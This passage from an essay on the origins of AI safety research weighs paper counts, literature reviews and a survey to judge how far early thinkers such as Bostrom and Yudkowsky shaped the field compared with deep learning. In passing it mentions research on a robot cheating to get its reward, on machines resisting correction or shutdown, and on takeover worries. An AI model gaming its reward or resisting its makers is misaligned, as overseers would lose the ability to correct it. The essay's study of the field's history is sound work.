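Few of the papers are on the subjects that MIRI's researchers chose. The largest group, with 657 papers, is on interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a neural network. The second-largest, with 457, is on alignment training, which means teaching a model to behave as people want. Just over 1 percent, or 27 papers, are on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners on which MIRI spent most of its technical effort.

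But counting only conference papers is unfair to MIRI in particular, because it stopped publishing most of its research in 2018 and people in its circle have always posted much of their work on forums. Including LessWrong posts in the count would show more of the pioneers' influence.

### Influence through ideas

Affiliations and acknowledgments also don't show where an author got an idea. Suppose a student with a university grant reads *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and studies how to stop a robot from cheating to get its reward. The team's test would find no link to the pioneers, despite that paper's ties to them. If a DeepMind researcher studied how to make image recognition resist noise, the test would find a link, even though that problem didn't come from Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

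Two reviews of the literature disagree about the field's origins, and the conclusions of each partly reflect its search terms. Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and credit *Concrete Problems* with turning their worries into a technical agenda. They searched for 114 safety terms, drawn partly from surveys of the five problems in that paper. The terms include "shutdown problem" and "corrigibility" (a machine's willingness to accept correction), so the search was bound to find papers that use the pioneers' vocabulary.

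For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched for much more general words, such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and ended up with 383 papers. Noisy data and outliers were the most common concern in these papers, and undesirable behaviour, the category that includes corrigibility, was the least common. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on safe technology, because its methods resemble those of control theory, reliability engineering and cybersecurity.

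The resemblance supports giving engineers like Leveson a larger place in the history, but it doesn't show that one group's work came from the other's, because two groups can arrive at similar methods separately. A general search will also return many papers on the reliability of ordinary classifiers, written by people who may never have thought about a machine that resists its makers.

Asking people what influenced them is more direct. In 2020 Rose surveyed about 200 people for Open Philanthropy, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work. Such work aims to improve the far future, often by reducing the risk of extinction. They rated how much various organisations and writings had increased the good they expected to do. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's works were among the strongest influences on every measure, along with FHI and 80,000 Hours, so some single authors' writings seemed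 to have mattered as much as whole organisations.

In the same survey, Open Philanthropy found that people had first encountered these ideas through many sources, most often a personal contact. More people named a class at school or university than named Bostrom's work. Others came through LessWrong or *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online. The median year of first contact was 2015. Bostrom's books and papers therefore probably did more to persuade people who were already interested than to attract new ones.

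This is good evidence that the pioneers' ideas influenced the people whom Open Philanthropy knew, but not that they influenced the field. The survey went only to people Open Philanthropy thought likely to do a great deal of good, and Rose acknowledged that the data were mainly about success stories. Not everyone surveyed worked on AI, and the answers mostly concern influences between 2015 and 2018, before the field's rapid growth. A survey of the outsiders who wrote the 804 papers might give a very different result.

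### Deep learning and language models

The timing of the growth strongly suggests that the technology drove it. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the Future of Life Institute made its first grants the following year. Yet safety papers still made up no more than 1 percent of those at the three conferences in 2022. Their number then rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. The arguments for worrying about superintelligence hadn't changed much by then, but ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and researchers now had capable systems to study. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, whose search ended in November 2023, found growth from 2016 onward and also attributed part of it to deep learning.

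Companies also had commercial reasons to pay for this work. A business that sells a chatbot wants it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, even if nobody there has heard of Bostrom. Alignment training, safeguards and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) together make up 40 percent of the safety papers. Much of that research would probably exist without the pioneers.

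It might have looked different, though. Much of today's alignment training builds on the 2017 method of learning from human comparisons. People worried about far more powerful machines had helped develop that method, and companies could start from it when they needed to control language models. The pioneers also helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started, so they had some part in the rise of deep learning, and the two causes cannot be separated completely.

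Deep learning explains how large the field became, and when, better than the pioneers' influence does. Their influence shows more clearly in the questions researchers study and in who was working on them before 2020. Tracing citations could improve on this judgment, since a paper that builds on *Superintelligence* or *Concrete Problems* will often cite it. But Roytburg and Miller avoided citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence, and authors often cite well-known works out of habit.

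Concern about AI has spread far beyond the safety organisations. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The pioneers don't necessarily deserve credit for this concern, since about half of those who answered Michie's takeover question in 1972 were already worried, years before Yudkowsky was born. Those researchers had no organisations to join or capable machines to study, and no field followed.
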